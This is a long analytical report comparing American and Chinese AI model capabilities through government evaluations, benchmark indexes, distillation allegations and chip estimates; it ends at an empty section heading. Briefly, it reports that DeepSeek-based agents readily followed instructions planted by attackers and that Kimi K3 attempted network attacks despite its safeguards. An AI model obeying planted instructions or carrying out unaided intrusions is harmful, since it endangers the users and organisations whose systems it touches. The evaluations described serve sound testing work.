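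"Effectively closed" makes sense compared with 2023, when the American lead was substantial. But Stanford HAI reports that DeepSeek's R1 was only 5 points behind the American leader on Arena in February 2025, and the gap grew to 39 points over the next thirteen months. The Index also raises doubts about Arena, citing Singh and colleagues, who found that training on Arena-style data improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena. They also warned that developers may be able to test variants of a model without making the results public. A high rating may therefore partly reflect efforts to win votes on Arena.

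### Whether the gap was growing

CAISI's chart showed the American and Chinese trend lines moving apart. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted this chart with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, on which the gap had stayed fairly steady.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one capability score for each model, so that analysts can compare models from different years. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

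Epoch calculates this figure by taking the best Chinese score on each day and finding the last time the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model caught up with the original GPT-4.

Later scores from Epoch AI support CAISI's finding that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5. Epoch's 1 September 2026 edition gives V4 149.2 and GPT-5 150.0, and Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Epoch and CAISI probably use some of the same public tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

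Epoch's method would still give a shorter lag than CAISI's. CAISI counted from the release of the model that V4 matched, while Epoch counts from the day an American model moved more than a point ahead. For V4, that was the release of GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, which makes the lag six and a half months. But GPT-5 Pro cleared the threshold by only 0.05 points. If V4 had scored a tenth of a point higher, the count would start with Gemini 3 Pro in November, and the lag would be about five months. A tenth of a point is far smaller than the uncertainty in V4's score, for which Epoch gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 147.5 to 151.2.

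Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot had released four days before V4, scored higher on the ECI, at 151.0. By Epoch's method, China as a whole was about five months behind American models in late April, and V4 was further behind.

A lag measured in months can also understate a difference in capability. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The average gap was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. The lag was only four months because American developers had recently gained those points unusually fast.

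The next table uses the September 2026 edition of the ECI to compare the best American and Chinese models every four months.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | 9.6 |
| 1 May 2025 | o3 (147.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 7.3 |
| 1 September 2025 | GPT-5 (150.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8) | 5.2 |
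| 1 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | 8.6 |
| 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | 10.7 |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 5.2 |

The gap widened from 5.2 points to 10.7 in the eight months before CAISI's evaluation. It had been narrowing before that, and by September 2026 it was back to 5.2, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. CAISI happened to publish on the date with the largest gap in the table. A single large release can move the gap by several points, so a trend over a few months is a poor predictor of the next few.

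Chinese sources give smaller gaps. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from about 9 per cent in May to 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. It also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University as saying that China is two to three months behind. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in good news, but the ECI also shows progress since May. The percentages, like Stanford's, mean little unless readers know the scale used.

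### CAISI's other evaluations

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI found that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every test, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber. It also found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

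In November CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek's V3.1. The two models tied at 40 per cent on Cybench, a cyber test. On CVE-Bench, another cyber test, the difference was more than modest: Kimi solved 50.5 per cent and V3.1 solved 36.7 per cent. Kimi also had the highest score of the seven models on one of the two mathematics tests, ahead of GPT-5.

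The next Chinese model to do better than V4 was GLM-5.2, from the Beijing developer Z.ai. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber, it matched Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

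The lag thus appears to have fallen from eight months to six in less than two months, but some of that drop may have come from CAISI's changes to the tests. The GLM-5.2 evaluation had no abstract reasoning domain, in which V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and it added a new cyber test that V4 had not taken. The two Chinese models scored within about 2 points of each other on seven of the eight tests they shared, including PortBench, where GLM-5.2 was 2 points behind. GLM-5.2 was 7 points ahead on the other test, the hacking challenges, where V4's score was partly an estimate.

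CAISI also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), China's best open-weight models overtook America's on Arena in December 2024 and stayed ahead. The United States leads overall because of its closed models.

### A government grading its rival

CAISI has a conflict of interest. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and assess international competition. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

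During the missile gap, the Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate of Soviet strength, whereas Lutnick's statement suggests that CAISI would please its superiors with a low estimate of China's. That is a reason to check CAISI's work closely, especially its choice of tests, which strongly affected the result.

Outsiders cannot fully check CAISI's results. Nobody else can rerun PortBench, though CAISI has promised fuller accounts of the test and its IRT method. CAISI's commitment to a fixed suite would also be more convincing if it had published a dated list beforehand. But if PortBench were public, developers could train on its questions, and it would soon stop being a held-out test. A government laboratory could instead let an independent body run the private tests and confirm the scores.

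Some evidence also supports CAISI. The ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI, built ARC-AGI-2, and V4 trailed on it by almost as much as on PortBench. The hacking challenges are public, and V4 did badly on those too. Epoch, which does not work for the American government, also puts V4 level with GPT-5. CAISI has published results that don't fit Lutnick's account, such as its finding that V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

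CAISI's test conditions also look reasonably fair. It ran V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings their developers recommended. For mathematics problems, it gave GLM-5.2 Z.ai's own prompt, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. It also tested the American models without some of their safeguards, so that refusals would not reduce their scores.

CAISI's choice of Chinese models to test is a less obvious problem. Its published capability tables include only open-weight Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.6 on the ECI in May 2026, more than GLM-5.2's 152.0 a month later, but it does not appear in CAISI's score table for GLM-5.2. An evaluation that leaves out a rival's strongest model will overstate the national gap, even if every score is correct.

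### Ranking the developers

National comparisons also hide large differences between companies. This table shows each developer's best score in the September 2026 edition of the ECI, with the range in which Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident the true score lies.

| Developer | Country | Best model | ECI | 90% range | Points behind leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | – |
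| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 | 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 | 5.4 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 | 6.1 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 | 7.3 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 | 7.3 |
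| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 | 10.5 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 139.7–145.3 | 20.0 |

Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress at the usual pace. Their ranges overlap almost completely, so the ECI can't show which was ahead. The next six developers, three of them Chinese, were within about 2 points of one another. The American lead over China therefore came from only Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had no measurable advantage over Moonshot, despite having far more money.

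Google DeepMind's position should be read with some caution, because its best entry is from Flash, its line of smaller and faster models, while its rivals' entries are their largest models. Google led the index as recently as December 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro.

The lead changed hands nine times between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and September 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI held it for about four-fifths of that time. Google DeepMind led twice, for 16 and 23 days, before OpenAI released a better model each time. Some of these changes may not have been real. In February 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, and the uncertainty ranges for both models were several points wide.

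DeepSeek's own lag hardly changed over the summer. Its August update of V4 Pro rose 6 points to 155.2, about the same as GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek had improved quickly, but only about as fast as the American frontier had roughly eight months before.

Developers can rank differently on different measures. In March 2026 OpenAI led the ECI with GPT-5.4 Pro but came fourth on Arena with 1,481 points, behind Anthropic, xAI and Google. Its Arena score was 22 points below Anthropic's, so voters would have preferred Anthropic's answers about 53 per cent of the time. A company choosing a chatbot might care more about Arena, while an analyst interested in hacking or software engineering would look at CAISI's separate test scores.

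Epoch AI also revises its scores as results come in. It gave Meta's Muse Spark 155.1 in an earlier 2026 edition and 152.6 in the September edition. This 2.5-point drop is larger than the gap between third and eighth place in the table, so the order of those six developers could change without any of them releasing a new model.

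## How Kimi K3 was judged in its first weeks

On 16 July 2026, twelve weeks after DeepSeek V4 came out, another Chinese developer, the Beijing start-up Moonshot, announced a much stronger model, Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with V4's 1.6 trillion. Axios reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* that the American lead was gone, and recalled that CAISI had put V4 about eight months behind only that spring.

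Moonshot had claimed less in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026). It conceded that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that there was "a noticeable gap in user experience". Some headlines did not reflect this, including Gordon's (2026) *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*.

### What the early reports rested on

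Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks that it chose itself. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) counted K3's wins. K3 beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on 30 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Nine of the 12 wins over Fable 5 were by less than two points, while K3 lost to it by almost ten points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions.

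Moonshot's choice of tests favoured vision and "agentic" work, in which a model uses software tools to complete a task in many steps. Together, these made up 24 of the 35 benchmarks. Moonshot included no tests of cyber skills, biology, chemistry or work with long documents, and hardly any of hard mathematics. In Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 judged from Moonshot's results that K3 was close to the American frontier in coding, but thought they could not establish that it was better overall than Opus 4.8 or Sol.

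Moonshot also used its own harness, the software that lets a model open files and run commands, for most of K3's coding tests. This could have given K3 an advantage, but on the one test for which Moonshot published both results, K3 scored 67.5 in the company's harness and 67.3 in another. The choice of benchmarks is a better reason for caution than how Moonshot ran them.

Arena's users, who vote without knowing which model wrote which answer, preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see). K3 also tied Sol in the general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Axios published the report on K3's first day and cautioned that the model had been available for only a few hours. Like Stanford's comparison, Arena's votes reveal little about how models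 handle harder problems.

The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 on its Intelligence Index, third behind Fable 5 and Sol, and called it "comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5". K3 also came second to Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's private test of office work. Moonshot could not have trained on those questions, so K3's gains went beyond preparation for public tests. But agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the index, and the index overlaps heavily with what Moonshot had chosen to report.

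### The cyber assessment

Two governments tested K3's cyber capabilities, which Moonshot had left out. On 23 July, CAISI and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 tasks on turning software flaws into working attacks, and a simulated company network that a model has to work through in 32 steps. The network exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours.

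The next table combines their results with the American average on ExploitBench reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Tasks on which the model reached the most severe level (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
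| Full completions of the network in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 |

K3 was better than GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but well behind the American models. Its average of 17 out of 32 steps in the simulated network attack may overstate how much of the work it did. The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

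Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. If K3's true rate were 30 per cent, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance of it completing the network at most once in ten attempts. If the true rate were 60 per cent, that chance would be less than one in 500. K3's true success rate may therefore be higher than one in ten, but it is very unlikely to match that of the best American models.

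UK AISI and CAISI described the assessment as preliminary. The way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run. They estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks and more kinds of cyber work, so K3's overall score has a wider margin of error. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The page, updated on 12 August, still covers only cyber, whereas CAISI had tested V4 in five domains.

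### How many months behind

CAISI measured V4's eight-month lag by looking back to when American models had the same capability. Estimating how long a follower will take to reach the leader's present capability requires a forecast.

The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same pace. Let *G* be the gap in points, *a* the number of points the leader gains in a year, and *b* the number the follower gains:

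backward-looking lag ≈ G / a

forward-looking lag ≈ G / b

If the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 18 points a year while the follower gains 12, the leader was at the follower's current level four months ago (the backward-looking lag), and the follower will reach the leader's current level in six months (the forward-looking lag). An analyst who reports only the backward-looking lag will make the follower look closer than it is.

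Models come out weeks or months apart, so a follower's model rarely has the same score as an earlier model from the leader. One way to estimate K3's lag is to find the American models that scored just above and just below it and count the time since each came out. The other is to fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. Trend lines depend less on the timing of a single release, but they hide a real change of pace. In scaling01's commentary, which gives both, the choice of index affected the estimated lag more than the choice of method did.

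| Index | Method | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis | Trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI | Nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 months |
| ECI, forward to Claude Mythos Preview | Chinese trend line | 11 months (range 8.7 to 14.4) |

These figures are estimates by one commentator, scaling01. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 calculated one of 155.5 from the available test results. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April under a restricted programme, had no ECI score either, so scaling01 converted its score on Anthropic's own version of the index to get 161.

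Epoch AI's September scores provide a partial check. K3 scored nearly 2 points above the estimate, but Fable 5's score had risen by 2.5 points since July, so the gap between them was slightly larger than the July figures implied.

The forward-looking figure depends on the starting date and the choice of trend line. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in March 2027, which is 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch but less than eight months after K3's. The shorter figure is the right one for estimating how long China would need from July. Moonshot's own trend line reaches 161 in December 2026, but an analyst who picks the fastest-improving company after seeing the results may mistake one lucky year for a lasting pace.

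Long extrapolations differ even more. The trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, while the trend lines on the ECI never cross. A policymaker could get either forecast for the same models by choosing the index.

In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi rejected the Axios verdict and judged K3 to be at least four months behind, with a best guess of six. An unofficial ECI score placed K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. K3 looked like a sudden leap partly because a country's best public score stays flat between releases, so the Chinese frontier appears to fall further behind each day until a new model makes the score jump.

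Both commentators relied on much the same early scores, so their assessments do not independently confirm the ECI estimate. They agree, however, that the gap had narrowed. Before K3, UK AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these estimates start from a model's release date, but developers finish their models earlier. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February, six weeks before the launch. If that was the same model, counting from February would lengthen the forward-looking lag from 11 months to more than 12.

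Chinese developers also test their models privately, so part of this error cancels out. If both sides wait two months before a release, comparing release dates gives the right backward-looking lag. American developers probably wait longer because they do more safety testing, which scaling01 suggests could add about a month.

The error could be larger if a developer has a much better model that outsiders can't test. The same commentator argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty about releasing systems with dangerous cyber and weapons-related capabilities. If so, K3 had caught up with one generation of American models when the next was already built but not yet released.

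Later events fit the theory without proving it. By mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. But the American developers may have finished some of those models after July. K3 could also have fallen six places even if each model that overtook it led by only a point or two.

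Analysts should allow for unreleased models but not assume without evidence that they exist. In 1960 the Air Force wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union had missiles that nobody had photographed. Mythos Preview is a better basis for an estimate because Anthropic published test results for it. In July, analysts had much less evidence about models that developers had only presumably finished.

### Distillation

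Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It can also mislead analysts, because the trained model may imitate the stronger one well on common tasks, which tend to resemble those in public tests, but do worse on unfamiliar ones. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation could produce models that appear comparable "on select benchmarks".

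On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to develop K3. He wrote that the government had "information" about this, but many AI researchers objected that he had given no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

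Xian's reply shows that Moonshot could not have built all of K3 from Fable's outputs, but it does not rule out a smaller contribution. Developers train a model on vast amounts of text, then refine it on selected tasks and answers, and they could add another model's outputs during that refinement. Other accounts also date Fable 5's launch to early June, 37 days before K3's. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models. According to Just Security, Anthropic alleged in February that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million of Claude's exchanges through over 24,000 fake accounts.

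K3's uneven results have been cited as evidence of distillation. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot might have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agentic tasks. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those answers would include few examples of such work, and K3 would be weak at it.

The explanation is plausible, but other results fit it badly. K3 also did poorly on FrontierMath, although Anthropic has no reason to block mathematics. Fable 5 refused most of the questions on GeneBench-Pro, a computational biology test, yet K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5 on it, according to thezvi. K3 may be weaker on long, hard problems of any kind. The security company Irregular found some support for this when it ran its own copy of K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short, well-defined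 cyber tasks.

The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a broader accusation on 8 September. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had systematically extracted capabilities from American models since late 2024, and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They said Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models since mid-2025.

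None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. China's commerce ministry had already denied the charge against Moonshot and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which stops short of claiming that Beijing ordered them.

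Even if the agencies are right about the traffic, its volume doesn't show how much it improved K3. thezvi judged that distillation clearly contributed but was far from the whole explanation. Abilities gained through distillation are still real, and a model that can break into a network is dangerous however it learned to. Distillation matters more for forecasts, because a developer that depends on the leader's outputs may stay close behind but will have less to copy as it catches up. The prediction that Chinese models will overtake American ones in 2027 assumes that they will keep improving at the same pace anyway.

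### What a lag is worth knowing for

A month before K3's release, CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argued that analysts should ask what Chinese models can do, not just how far behind they are. If a Chinese model can run a cyber campaign on its own, it threatens the United States even if an American model is better at it. CNAS warned that relative rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

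K3's relative result in the cyber assessment, 17 steps against 28.5, was reassuring for Washington. In absolute terms, however, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once it had initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it within days.

CNAS also wanted the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release. The joint assessment took a week and was much narrower than the department's three earlier assessments, which took weeks or months.

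Absolute measurement is also difficult, because someone has to decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to count. Comparisons help with that decision. *Red Lines* itself uses a comparison when it cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's agents were easier to hijack than American ones. Absolute measures also don't show how long a government could slow its own developers before China caught up. Estimating that requires the forward-looking lag.

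Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in September that American companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. She argues that the size of lead that feels safe depends much more on perceived threats than on benchmarks.

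As evidence, she examines Chinese advantages people cite whenever benchmarks show China behind. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. Prominent researchers have returned to China from America, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. In her view, people who already fear losing a race seize on such advantages and overreact to them.

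Qian's examples show that some popular arguments are weak, but they don't show that fear alone explains the demand for a larger lead. Estimates of the lag after one release range from about one month to six, which gives a cautious government a reason to want some margin. She also overstates her case by describing China as nowhere close to catching up, since the gap on the ECI halved between May and September. Her strongest point is that nobody in Washington would say how many months of lead would be enough. If officials never set that number, they can't use any measurement of the lag to tell whether they have reached it.

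## How many chips DeepSeek and Huawei had

A forecast of how quickly Chinese developers will improve depends partly on how many chips they can use. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, publishes a full count, so outsiders have to estimate. By January 2025, DeepSeek was reported to have trained a model for less than $6 million and to have $1.6 billion worth of servers. Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to more than 800,000.

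### What the $5.6 million covered

The low DeepSeek figure is for V3, the model it released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies the total hours the company's chips spent on training by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with American export controls.

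| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on general text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training to refine its answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the whole job would have taken about 57 days.

Outsiders can check whether the hours are plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a short piece of text). V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

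6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or a sixth of the H800's top speed in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. This is believable because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses different formulas and estimates 2.5 million GPU-hours, about 10 per cent below DeepSeek's total. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes a much lower hourly price.

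These checks support the figure for one successful training run. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation also omits salaries and, apparently, the cost of building the R1 reasoning model, whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

### What the $1.6 billion covered

In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated DeepSeek's total stock at around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it.

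| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| $5.576 million | What would it cost to rent the chips for V3's final training? |
| More than $500 million | How much had DeepSeek spent on hardware, at the very least? |
| About $1.6 billion | How much did all its servers cost? |
| $944 million | How much does it cost to operate them? |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, 4 per cent of its estimated stock of 50,000, in less than two months. Renting the whole stock for a year at $2 per chip per hour would cost $876 million, 157 times the cost of training V3. DeepSeek's figure for V3 and the analysts' estimate of its stock could therefore both be right.

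Patel and colleagues say that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is a fairer comparison for DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure than the billions that American developers raise. DeepSeek's training was still several times cheaper, but Sonnet was six months older. By one estimate that Patel and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of four each year, so six months would account for a factor of two in the difference.

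The estimate of 50,000 chips is harder to check than V3's cost, because Patel and colleagues explain little about how they reached it. It also combines chips of very different quality. They thought DeepSeek had about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, so most of the other 30,000 would have to be H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia designed for China. An H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed. For training, the whole stock would be equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. It would be equivalent to more for answering users' questions, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H20 does this faster than the H100.

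### Smuggled and rented chips

A count of the chips a company owns legally may also miss its most important ones. In December 2025 The Information, citing six people, reported that DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Blackwells, the Nvidia chips that followed Hopper. Nvidia is not allowed to sell Blackwells to China. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, dealers had the chips installed legally in Southeast Asia, then took the servers apart and moved them through customs under false pretences. Customs records would not reveal such a shipment.

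PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) puts the reported number of chips at 2,000 to 2,300, about the size of the V3 cluster. DeepSeek denied using Blackwells, and Nvidia called the smuggling story "far-fetched". Liberal.gr's *Η DeepSeek φέρεται να εκπαίδευσε το νέο της μοντέλο* reports that two months later a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

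Unemployment Labs, a non-profit group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, produced physical evidence in November 2026. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers. The processor cores on a chip share the work of generating them, so the number of cores affects which value ends up where. Hopper chips have 132 cores, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes most of the values but leaves a few almost unchanged. The group searched about 6 trillion combinations of core layout and starting number for ones that reproduced these few values.

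The group found Blackwell patterns in six Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro. When the group tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, it gave the right answer each time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. For V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers the group selected, while an H100 could not reproduce them.

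This is strong evidence about where the models' initial values came from, but weaker evidence about the rest of the training, which DeepSeek could have done on other chips. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* adds that, by mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips, and the public code did not yet cover V4-Pro.

The fingerprints also cannot show where the chips were. Chinese companies can apparently rent Blackwells abroad without breaking American law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. The Information described servers with eight chips each, which fits V4-Flash's 148-core pattern. But V4-Pro had the 152-core pattern of the GB200 and GB300, which Nvidia sells mostly in racks of 72, so DeepSeek may have obtained those chips another way, such as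 by renting them.

Such racks do reach China, however. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, in The Straits Times, describes how Bloomberg found one. A company had offered the equipment in a Shanghai data centre as collateral for a loan, and the lender's filings included a serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database, which identified a GB300 rack. Filings like these can prove that hardware is present, but they establish only a minimum amount.

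Unemployment Labs estimated that V4-Pro needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. It estimated that some of the clusters cost $200 million to $300 million, at about $70,000 per installed chip, which implies roughly 2,900 to 4,300 chips per cluster. By comparison, the Chinese company ByteDance reportedly had access to 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia, which a count of chips inside China would miss.

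Smuggling could also supply a single developer without much effect on the national balance. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) cites a $2.5 billion smuggling case that the US Justice Department announced in March 2026. If all that money had bought Blackwells at $70,000 each, it would have paid for about 36,000. That is less than 1 per cent of the chips Nvidia was expected to sell in 2026, but enough for at least eight clusters of the size Unemployment Labs described.

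### Counting chips from above

Smuggled and rented chips both need buildings, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI's data-centre researchers combine satellite images with building permits and company announcements. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the researchers count and measure the cooling units outside a building to estimate how much power it can use. They check this estimate against permits for generators and grid connections. They then use the power estimate to work out how many chips the building could hold.

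Suppose an analyst estimates from a site's cooling units that it can use 100 megawatts. The site can run 50,000 chips if each needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, or about 71,000 if each needs 1.4 kilowatts. Getting the type of chip wrong could cause a much larger error in the estimate of the site's compute. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its Blackwell chips.

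Satellite analysis works best in the United States, where analysts can also use permits and company announcements. A satellite image cannot show whether the racks are full or who is renting them. Local media described the Shanghai site as designed for up to 800,000 servers, while the loan filings identified one rack and one server. An estimate based on the size of the site would mostly reflect its planned capacity, not the number of chips installed.

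### Huawei's output in 2025

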